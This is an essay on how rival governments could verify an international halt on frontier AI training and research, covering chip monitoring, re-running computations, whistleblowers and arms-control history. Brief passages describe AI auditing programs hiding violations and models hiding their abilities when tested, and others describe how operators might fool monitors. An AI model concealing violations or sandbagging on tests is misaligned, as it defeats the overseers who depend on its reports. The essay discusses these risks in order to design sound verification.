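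Network taps are another way to address the gap. Secret work is useful only if its results get out, so inspectors can require the operator to account for everything that leaves the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that hashes the traffic and removes hidden signals, which an operator could otherwise send in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers. A trained model would then be stuck inside the cluster, and memory wipes would eventually destroy it, provided they included the disks.

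Re-running also can't show whether the recorded program was allowed. It can confirm that the program produced a certain output, but someone still has to read the program and decide whether it is training a model. The gateway proposal does not address that question.

#### Why honest runs differ

An honest operator can fail a re-run because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips do billions of additions in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with random choice switched off, produced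 80 different answers.

This would make a simple pass-or-fail check unreliable. If 1 per cent of honest segments failed because of rounding, 300 samples would produce about three false alarms, as many failures as you would expect from an operator cheating on 1 per cent of segments. An honest government might therefore be accused of cheating, and one that was caught cheating could blame rounding.

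Karvonen and colleagues tolerate the noise and measure it. Their method gives both machines the same random numbers, after which more than 98 per cent of tokens match. At 98 per cent, an honest answer of 300 tokens would match in full only about once in 400 tries, so they score how far each mismatched token was from the expected one and average the scores over many tokens. In their tests, 300 tokens were enough to separate honest runs almost perfectly from runs that used a cruder, compressed version of the model. The method was less good at detecting a small change to one model's randomness setting when the two machines used different chips, because honest runs then differed more.

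Tolerating noise lets a cheat hide some messages or extra work in it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that much of the noise isn't random. Repeated runs usually matched in every bit when they used the same type of chip, the same software and settings, and the same number of requests in a batch. An operator would mainly have to add the batch size to its record, which is one number for each pass through the model. The exceptions came from certain routines for compressed models, in which parallel sums finish in an unpredictable order. An agreement could ban those routines.

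Cankaya also wrote software that predicts the exact output of several types of Nvidia chip without running on one. That could help Chinese inspectors, who might not be allowed to own the American chips they were checking. He validated it on a complete pass through a model with only 4 billion weights, and the experiments covered Nvidia chips but not Huawei's.

His results also show that exact matching would miss some hidden requests. An operator who slips a secret request into a batch changes the batch size, which ideally changes the rounding enough to detect. But when the server was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size made no difference to the result, and for some shorter inputs, neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results. Inspectors would therefore still need to account for the total work.

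Another approach is the zero-knowledge proof, in which the operator proves mathematically that a computation was correct without disclosing its contents. These proofs are very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, not counting a similar time for preparation. Checking only a sample of the computations makes the method more practical, since 300 such proofs would take under three days, but a frontier model may be a hundred times larger. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats these proofs as a second choice, to adopt if they mature.

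For now, re-running needs machines that handle the operator's code, weights and customer data, so it reveals far more than a power meter does. The mathematics is well developed, but nobody has yet built a secure place to do the re-running.

### Building checks into the chip

A chip could also report what it has run. Many processors already support confidential computing, in which the chip runs a program in a sealed area and uses a secret key to sign a statement identifying the program. If the signature is genuine, it shows that a particular model ran in a particular configuration. The inspector receives only the signed statement, so the method can be very precise while exposing very little.

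Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers its use for inference near-term and estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement in two to three years. The main cloud companies have the hardware but don't yet offer the feature in their inference products, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents it. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, describes the existing features as a patchwork and proposes extending them to whole data centres, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could consult.

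A more ambitious design, proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), would put a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. This processor could log the chip's work and count the FLOP in a job across many chips, which is the number that a training cap limits. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the design as still at an early stage. Even if it were finished, owners would have to adapt, replace or switch off the millions of chips already in use.

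### Equipment that neither side trusts

Confidential computing works between a company and its regulator because both can trust the chip maker. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which each could inspect the code before it ran on the others' private data. He thinks the approach is good enough for commercial models, but that relying on it against a determined effort by the United States or China would be foolhardy.

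The problem is worse when one of those countries made the chip. Nvidia is subject to American law, so Chinese officials would have to trust that nobody in the United States had built in a back door or copied the secret keys. American officials would have the same worry about Huawei. Inspecting the chip isn't enough to rule out tampering. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a saboteur could weaken a chip's random-number generator by changing only the impurities added to some transistors, which leaves the visible layout unchanged.

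The operator fears that a tap or a re-running machine will send its secrets to the inspector's government, while the inspector fears that the operator has altered the device to report permitted work regardless of what the chips are computing. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya calls the taps a critical point of failure for both parties. A neutral manufacturer wouldn't help much, because each government would suspect the other of having infiltrated it.

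In designs by Cankaya and others at MIRI, each side relies on its own electronics instead of a chip that both must trust. The only shared parts are simple optical ones that either side can take apart. A glass splitter sends the same light to the inspector's tap and onwards to its destination. The inspector can trust the tap because his own government built it. A second splitter, on the tap's output, lets the operator read everything that goes to the inspector. The operator knows what the hashes should be, so he would notice any extra data and doesn't have to trust the tap.

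*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses the same principle for its gateway. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

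This seems the most promising answer for rivals, because they would check cables and glass instead of microscopic circuits, which are almost impossible to verify. It still requires physical security. An operator might bypass the splitter with another cable, so someone has to watch the building continuously. The machines that re-run samples are also too complex for either side to predict every bit of their output, so their designers have to restrict what can leave the room.

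### Plans that combine the methods

The fullest plan for keeping both sides' secrets is *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a group led by the University of Oxford. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms, efficient training across scattered sites, and treaties that cover even military and intelligence uses of AI. Simple, single-purpose devices in each data centre would commit the operator to a record of its work. The data would later go to a separate data centre that both governments had checked and continued to oversee. Agreed programs there would check the data against the commitments and the rules, and release only the results.

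The inspector's tests could also stay secret, which matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons might itself contain dangerous information, and an operator who knew the questions could prepare a model to pass. The plan also makes the trust problem more manageable, since two governments can guard one building more closely than a thousand, although a break-in there would expose more.

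Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified if governments adopted them today, but could be after five years of serious effort. That is encouraging for a treaty planned well ahead, but much less so if automated AI research is close, as the employees warned in July 2026 that it could be.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the second plan, which has six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. The first three are chip security features, network taps, and power meters and other sensors combined with re-running computations. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but they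 expect that a cheat could get round the first three layers until research progresses substantially.

Six layers are much more useful than one if they fail independently. Three such layers, each with an even chance of missing a violation, would all miss it only one time in eight. But a government that keeps its staff loyal or frightened weakens all three human layers at once. Those layers could also start soonest, so a halt agreed in the next year or two would depend on insiders about as heavily as the discovery of the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

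Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, which suits a limit on frontier training better than it suits MIRI's cap. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times MIRI's cap. A violation just above that cap could be smaller than the system is designed to detect.

A group of Chinese and Western researchers published the newest plan on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) turn what a government wants to know into concrete claims that somebody could check. They then discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research, testing and contact with public authorities.

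Their most useful contribution may be their focus on research that both countries can trust. Chinese officials might refuse to install a tap built by an American laboratory, even an excellent one. If engineers from both countries had designed the tap and tried to defeat it together, the officials could at least ask their own experts about it.

### The pilots

Working systems are still tiny. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on one rack of H200s. The firm is also working on power analysis, packet hashing and memory wipes. The claims it has chosen to verify are realistic for a halt, such as that a group of chips is doing only inference or that it is serving a particular approved model.

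Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to test a verification system by attacking it. The project will install the system on two servers, each with eight H100s, inside a government-funded research institute that runs them for real users. The system will check where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded, by comparing power readings, network measurements and the chips' signed statements with a declared list of jobs. The institute will then try to break the system by swapping firmware, forging signatures, faking power readings and tampering with the hardware. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance and has agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

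These rules make the project more informative than a company's demonstration of its own product. To pass, the system has to meet the 10 per cent target for power readings and detect when someone moves the chips or exceeds the approved traffic. Lucid has not yet reported results. It says that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips and that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

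Amodo's own progress report on the field reaches a similar conclusion. According to Lucid, the report finds that the algorithms for re-running have advanced well, but most of the work needed to turn them into an installed system has not. It grades the security of the re-running machines, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track", and work on attacks against a re-running system as not started. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, says the same report places most of 17 lines of engineering work in those two categories.

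Lucid aims to develop the main components and have a competent team try to break them within 18 months. If it meets that schedule, the first system to be independently attacked will cover 16 chips, the same number that MIRI's draft would let anyone own without monitoring.

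## Checking that forbidden research has stopped

A hidden stock of chips that looks harmless when a halt begins may become dangerous as algorithms improve. Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a dangerous model today, and the computation needed falls to a third each year. Today, the run would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days. In a little over four years, 10^24 FLOP would be enough, and 100 H100s could match the result in the same time, in a room with ordinary air conditioning.

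Research leaves much less to photograph or measure than a data centre does, so governments would have to rely more on people to verify a ban on it.

### How fast the need for computation falls

The threefold figure is common but uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that put the fall at roughly two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines models' measured abilities with their training computation and release dates, gives a central estimate of sixfold and a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress means matching an existing model with less computation, as a covert project would do at first.

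| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

At the top rate, negotiators would have to revise a training cap almost as soon as they had agreed on it.

A halt would probably slow the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, much of the apparent progress came from developers using more computation each year, and it would fade once training runs stopped growing. A small hidden cluster would also gain less from such methods than a large one. However, the evidence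 relies on extrapolation and doesn't rule out new methods that work well at small scale.

There would also be fewer people looking for improvements. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Progress might fall less than effort, because the people who carried on might be unusually good. A member of MIRI's governance team guesses that progress would drop to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped. At a third of the threefold rate, a hundredfold fall would take between 12 and 13 years instead of four, which is still shorter than a 20-year halt.

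### How much research fits on a few chips

Limits on chips alone might slow research, since researchers need computation to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computation past researchers used. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training, that were used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation in the experiments reported in the original paper and noted the hardware. The inventors of the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100.

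Barnett's list is the source of the claim that about two thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s. His table gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 15 of those used the equivalent of 16 H100s or less. The figures for total computation are more complete, and 24 of the 36 took less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft. The draft's chip limits would therefore have blocked only about a third of this research.

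Of the 28 innovations from before 2024, 23 stayed below 10^22 FLOP, but only one of the eight from 2024 did. The table has no hardware figure for any of those eight. Barnett estimates that the computation used in such experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's cap for a whole training run. Chip limits might therefore slow future research more than the two-thirds figure suggests.

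Other limits of the study point the same way. The papers report experiments that worked and usually omit earlier failures. Barnett also leaves out later tests at larger scale and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economise, so a team working under a halt might manage with fewer. Barnett also doesn't measure how much each innovation helped, so a third of the list could account for much more or much less than a third of the progress.

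Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, according to practitioners Scher cites. A covert team could therefore have many promising ideas but not know which ones worked at scale until it tried them on a bigger cluster. If the only big clusters are declared ones, that gives verifiers another chance to catch the team.

### Deciding what is forbidden

The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research on more capable models, more efficient training, training across scattered sites, better chip designs and chip manufacturing. There is good reason to restrict research on scattered training. MIRI reports a simulation in which less than $4 billion of hardware, split into clusters too small to require monitoring, could complete a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP.

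An international office would sort restricted research into banned work and work that may continue under monitoring. But MIRI's team admits it has no good working definition of restricted research, and Scher's later paper does not resolve the question.

Barnett's list illustrates the difficulty, because 13 of its 36 innovations are faster or more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. One of them, FlashAttention, speeds up a central step in the transformer. A company that only served existing models would want improvements like this to cut its costs, but the same code would also make a forbidden training run cheaper. Under a vague rule, a cheating government could pass off its research as cost-cutting, and an honest one could be accused of cheating over ordinary engineering.

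Scher suggests that laboratories doing permitted but sensitive work register their plans in advance. Inspectors who found unregistered work would have less need to argue about its purpose, because avoiding registration would itself be a violation. This seems more workable than trying to write a perfect definition of forbidden research, though it would give officials a lot of power over computer science.

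For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft allows only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check that the code used nothing else. A covert team could then not test a new algorithm at scale on a declared cluster without showing it to inspectors. Scher ranks this among the most useful checks. It does nothing about small experiments, which need no approval, or about training runs on hidden chips. Better training data would also be hard to detect, because methods for proving which data went into a model are not ready to use.

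### How many people matter

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in technical reports on six models or model families, including GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and roughly doubled this to allow for companies that publish no such lists. For the much smaller group critical to frontier work, they cite David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge budget.

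Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the most relevant chip companies, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher's paper treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. If verifiers interviewed 30,000 people twice a year, and each interviewer did 200 interviews a year, they would need 300 interviewers, which two great powers could afford.

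Under the draft, the authorities would track where these researchers worked, and American and Chinese officials would interview them. Job records could show that several specialists had left for an unknown employer. Governments could also make permitted work more attractive. The draft's model for this is the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research after the Soviet Union collapsed.

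A list of known researchers will miss new ones. A government could train promising graduates inside a secret programme from the start, so they would never publish a paper or join a company. They would take longer to become useful than known researchers, so the gap probably matters more in the tenth year of a halt than in the first.

Interviews have a weakness too, because the draft would let the researcher's own government oversee them to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials. An engineer from a covert state project would be unlikely to speak freely with his employer listening. Better lie detectors might help, and Scher proposes funding research on them, while noting that scientists have not shown that polygraphs can screen people reliably. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because governments could abuse the results. That caution seems justified, since a government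 could use a working lie detector to find whistleblowers before they talked.

### Auditors inside the companies

Declared organisations are much easier to check. OpenAI, for example, might stop developing models and only build products from existing ones. American and Chinese auditors would then work there full-time to confirm that the staff had switched to product work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

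AI could do much of the reading. In Scher's proposal, a program would scan an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations. Inspectors would have to be sure that the program saw everything and that nobody had tricked it. The program might also deliberately hide a violation if the model behind it had goals that conflicted with the check.

Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. If training computation has not grown but new models keep getting better, somebody is probably doing forbidden research. This would work only on models that developers hand over, and models that recognise a test can hide their abilities.

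Auditors can't work inside a laboratory that a government won't acknowledge. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects states that keep inspectors out of military data centres to keep them out of classified research programmes too. The problem would remain even if no state had such a programme, because states could not confirm that their rivals had none. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of detecting covert projects.

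### What whistleblowers need

A secret AI project could involve many people who do none of the research. Baker and colleagues list the officials who order the project, the builders and maintenance staff of its data centre, the suppliers of chips and electricity, and the clerks who handle contracts. The engineers who fool the monitoring equipment would also know about the project. Some employees could expose a violation without knowing there was one. If a government declares that a group of chips is used for hospital software, a technician who has never seen such software there can contradict the declaration.

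The chance that somebody reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who know | Chance of a report in a year if p is 1 in 1,000 | If p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 500 | 39% | 5% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
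| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows the right value of p, and a state that its workers fear can push it very low. The Soviet biological weapons programme, with tens of thousands of workers, went 14 years without a high-level defector. But p might be higher for AI if the staff thought the project could kill their families.

A state can keep p low by choosing loyal staff, telling each of them as little as possible, watching them closely and threatening their relatives. It can also stop a message from getting out. Encryption is little help if the state has tampered with the sender's computer or pointed a camera at the screen.

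Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees make regular visits to a building that the verifiers control. Everyone would go and stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not single anyone out. Each employee could privately read the government's declarations about their own work and point out anything false. The verifiers would also have to check that the government had sent the right people, for example by comparing names with publication records and testing whether visitors knew their supposed jobs. This is a clever way to get around surveillance, but it covers only employees the government has declared. It might still expose a secret project if a declared employee had noticed something odd.

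The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and it would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers or their families. Member states would offer them asylum, provide travel documents and coordinate safe transit. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, does not protect informants from their own governments.

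Some of this has precedents. A 1949 American law allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but Scher and colleagues think it might need a supplement to cover AI whistleblowers clearly.

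MIRI describes whistleblower protections as easy to implement because they need no new technology. That is right for an employee of an American company that breaks the rules against its government's wishes. It is much too optimistic for a state project, because the government running the project would also control the border. Other countries can promise asylum, but they can't get an employee's family out of the country. The promise would help most when staff already travel abroad, so a rule that let sensitive researchers and their families travel together might help more than a large reward. A government that refused to accept such a rule would also give its rivals some information.

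### When AI does the research

All these checks assume that research needs human researchers, and AI is making that less true. According to IFP's summary, the employees' letter of July 2026 claims that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research.

Scher wrote in June 2026 that people were still important to the research, but he expected AI's share of it to grow substantially within several years. He thinks AI would probably do a large share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time a halt took effect. A covert project could accept more mistakes than a company with paying customers, so it might rely on AI sooner.

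With p at 1 in 1,000, if automation cut the number of people who knew about a project from 500 to 50, the chance of a report in a year would fall from 39 to 5 per cent. The missing specialists would also be harder to notice, because there would be fewer of them. Somebody would still have to order the project and, for now, people would have to install the chips and repair the cooling. They could report a secret building, but they may have no idea what the machines inside are working on.

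Verification is easier in some ways when AI systems do the research. Monitoring AI intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train models to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could undo that training in its own copy of a model, but it would need engineers to do so, and those engineers might report the violation themselves.

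Scher also suggests keeping models from becoming good at AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of their training data. That might have worked better a few years ago. If the July letter is right, the companies already have models that can do much of AI research, and a halt would leave them in use. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research substantially just by running. A halt agreed now could not safely rely on that judgement, so inspectors would need to check what users ask declared models to do, as well as whether anyone is training new ones.

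Much smaller numbers of hidden chips would then matter. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If each copy needs eight, the 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents that might escape monitoring could run between 1,250 and 62,500 copies. Chips running copies can't run experiments at the same time, and researchers disagree about how much a shortage of experiments would slow automated research. But Scher, writing about secret data centres, seems right to conclude that once AI can do the research, a covert project needs only computing power, and the main task of verification becomes finding its chips.

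## What inspections give away

A government searching for hidden chips would like its inspectors to enter any building in a rival's country and read any file, but that would expose the rival's military bases, intelligence work and most valuable industry. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this exposure is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Fear of cheating alone can't explain it, because an honest state could let the other side look. But an inspector who can see whether a base holds banned missiles can also see how to attack it.

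### The conditions for a deal

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that may arm and one that watches it. In each round, the watcher either offers concessions on the issue in dispute or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state chooses whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then chooses whether to arm in secret, which is costly and may fail. The watcher may get evidence of cheating before the next round, and is more likely to if the other state allowed monitoring. The results are similar when both states can arm and both can inspect.

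A deal must give inspectors enough access that the chance of detection deters cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by using what it learns to break the deal and attack or out-arm the other state. If the minimum access needed to deter cheating is above the maximum that is safe to give, the two states can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

The first condition has a simple form if we ignore the discounting of future gains. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a round, τ the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, k the cost of the attempt, G the gain from success compared with getting caught, and R what the deal is worth to the state that might cheat. Cheating doesn't pay when

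R × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k.

Suppose λ is 20 per cent, G is 160, k is 2 and R is 50. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 30, and the expected loss reaches 30 when the chance of detection is 50 per cent. For the second condition, suppose the deal is worth 28 more to the watcher than an attack, but each secret its inspectors collect makes an attack more rewarding. Suppose also that what they learn is worth 40 times the chance of detection at a site with few other secrets, and 70 times that chance at a site that also does military work.

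| Chance of detecting cheating | Loss a cheater expects (must be at least 30) | Value of secrets at a separate site (must be at most 28) | Value of secrets at a shared site (must be at most 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22 | 12 | 21 |
| 40% | 26 | 16 | 28 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| 70% | 38 | 28 | 49 |
| 90% | 46 | 36 | 63 |

At the separate site, a deal is possible if inspections have a 50 to 70 per cent chance of detecting cheating. No deal is possible at the shared site, because access becomes unsafe once the chance of detection exceeds 40 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent a deal requires.

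In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections gave away no secrets, however strong the temptation to cheat. The state could open up until any cheating was certain to be detected, and the watcher would be no worse off than without a deal, because the state would then be arming anyway. This is encouraging for AI, where the temptation could be enormous, and it suggests that research on protecting secrets during inspections may matter as much as research on detecting cheating.

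The model assumes that a state reveals a new weapon as soon as it has one, because doing so gives it bargaining power. This assumption fits AI badly, since a government with a secret AI system might prefer to say nothing and keep benefiting from the deal. In the example, the minimum chance of detection needed for an agreement would then rise from 50 to 75 per cent, and even the separate site could not support one.

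### What the historical cases show

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The CIA had people in the inspection teams and was working with his domestic enemies. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. They also needed access to the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

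In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspections could reveal that Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The great powers had limited battleships by treaty in 1922 and 1930, but those treaties needed no inspectors because spies and newspapers could follow the years of work on a large ship. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, and the powers never agreed to such limits.

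The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s show how a change in method can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. For a missile factory, American negotiators proposed a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

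These cases show that officials in very different settings worried about exposure. They are weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome, since a government that simply wants to keep arming also has good reason to complain about spies. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented.

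### Where AI falls

How severe the problem is depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and that access exposes more secrets when integration is high.

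Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why states accept intrusive nuclear inspections. Warships, by contrast, have many uses but are easy to recognise, so foreign intelligence can often check a limit on them without entering the shipyard.

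Vaynman and Volpe place technologies in a "dead zone" if they are widely used and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They list five: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology has an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Space technology caused a dispute in the late 1970s, when Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check.

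Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. A military system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, so inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell which kind it is. As AI spreads through armies and industries, that access would expose more and more about both.

Their argument is persuasive for a ban on military AI, but less so for a halt. A halt would forbid all frontier training, so inspectors wouldn't have to separate military training from civilian. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That would have made tanks easier to detect, but everybody would have had to give up cars and lorries. A halt would similarly mean giving up better civilian models.

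A halt would reduce integration much less, because hospitals, banks and spies would still use existing models on the same chips. In Vaynman and Volpe's data, countries have reached agreements on technologies that are recognisable but widely used by relying on national intelligence or tightly limited inspections. That may be the best verification possible for a halt. But the data exclude components such as microprocessors, so they don't directly test a treaty about chips.

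### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, partly because they couldn't settle how many inspections to allow. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet government expected them to be spies, and it had some reason to. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that President Eisenhower's government had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

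The American figures came from a rule of one inspection for every five unexplained tremors. Dean (1963), the chief American negotiator at the Geneva disarmament talks, recalled in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such tremors a year, which implied 12 inspections. The Americans counted more and wanted up to 20. By November 1962 Dean had lowered the American figure to between eight and ten. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, offered two or three. Dean replied that this would mean one in practice, because Washington could never risk using its last inspection and would argue endlessly about using the second.

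The two governments then disagreed about what Dean had said. Kuznetsov later claimed that Dean had accepted three, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev seems to have believed that Washington would settle for between two and four. President Kennedy corrected him on 28 December in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), repeating the figure of eight to ten and offering to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. He also conceded that a suspicious tremor might come from beside a secret defence installation, which he called "a real problem". Khrushchev answered in January that inspections were unnecessary and that he had offered them only for the sake of agreement.

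On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain asked for seven inspections a year and seven automatic seismic stations, according to an official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered six inspections or even five, if the two sides could agree on how they would work. Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. On 15 July he withdrew even his offer of two or three, according to an American telegram quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty provided for no inspections, and underground tests remained legal and became routine.

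If five of 60 unexplained tremors had been illegal tests, inspectors choosing at random would have had a 23 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site under the quota of three inspections, and a 47 per cent chance under the quota of seven. In practice, they would have picked the most suspicious tremors and done better.

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is much the same fear as the Admiralty's, and escorting inspectors to an earthquake zone would not have removed it entirely. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff were another obstacle, besides the number of inspections. They wanted to keep testing, and their opposition could have led the Senate to reject a treaty.

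### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention came close to getting inspectors in 2001. Since 1995, its members had been negotiating a protocol that would require them to declare relevant laboratories and factories and allow visits to some of them. On 25 July the American negotiator rejected the text and any amended version of it, objecting that the protocol would expose secrets without catching cheats (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*).

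The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. The list of sites would therefore be nearly random, as would the sample that inspectors visited, and most visits would be in countries that were unlikely to cheat. Inspectors might still learn business secrets, even from the layout of a production line. The United States also had the most to lose, because it had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described.

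Mahley did not think the protocol's safeguards would solve the problem, because a company that used them fully could still not be sure what an inspector had inferred, and its refusals might make an innocent site look guilty. He also claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If he was right, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off does not explain why the talks failed, because no amount of access would have revealed enough.

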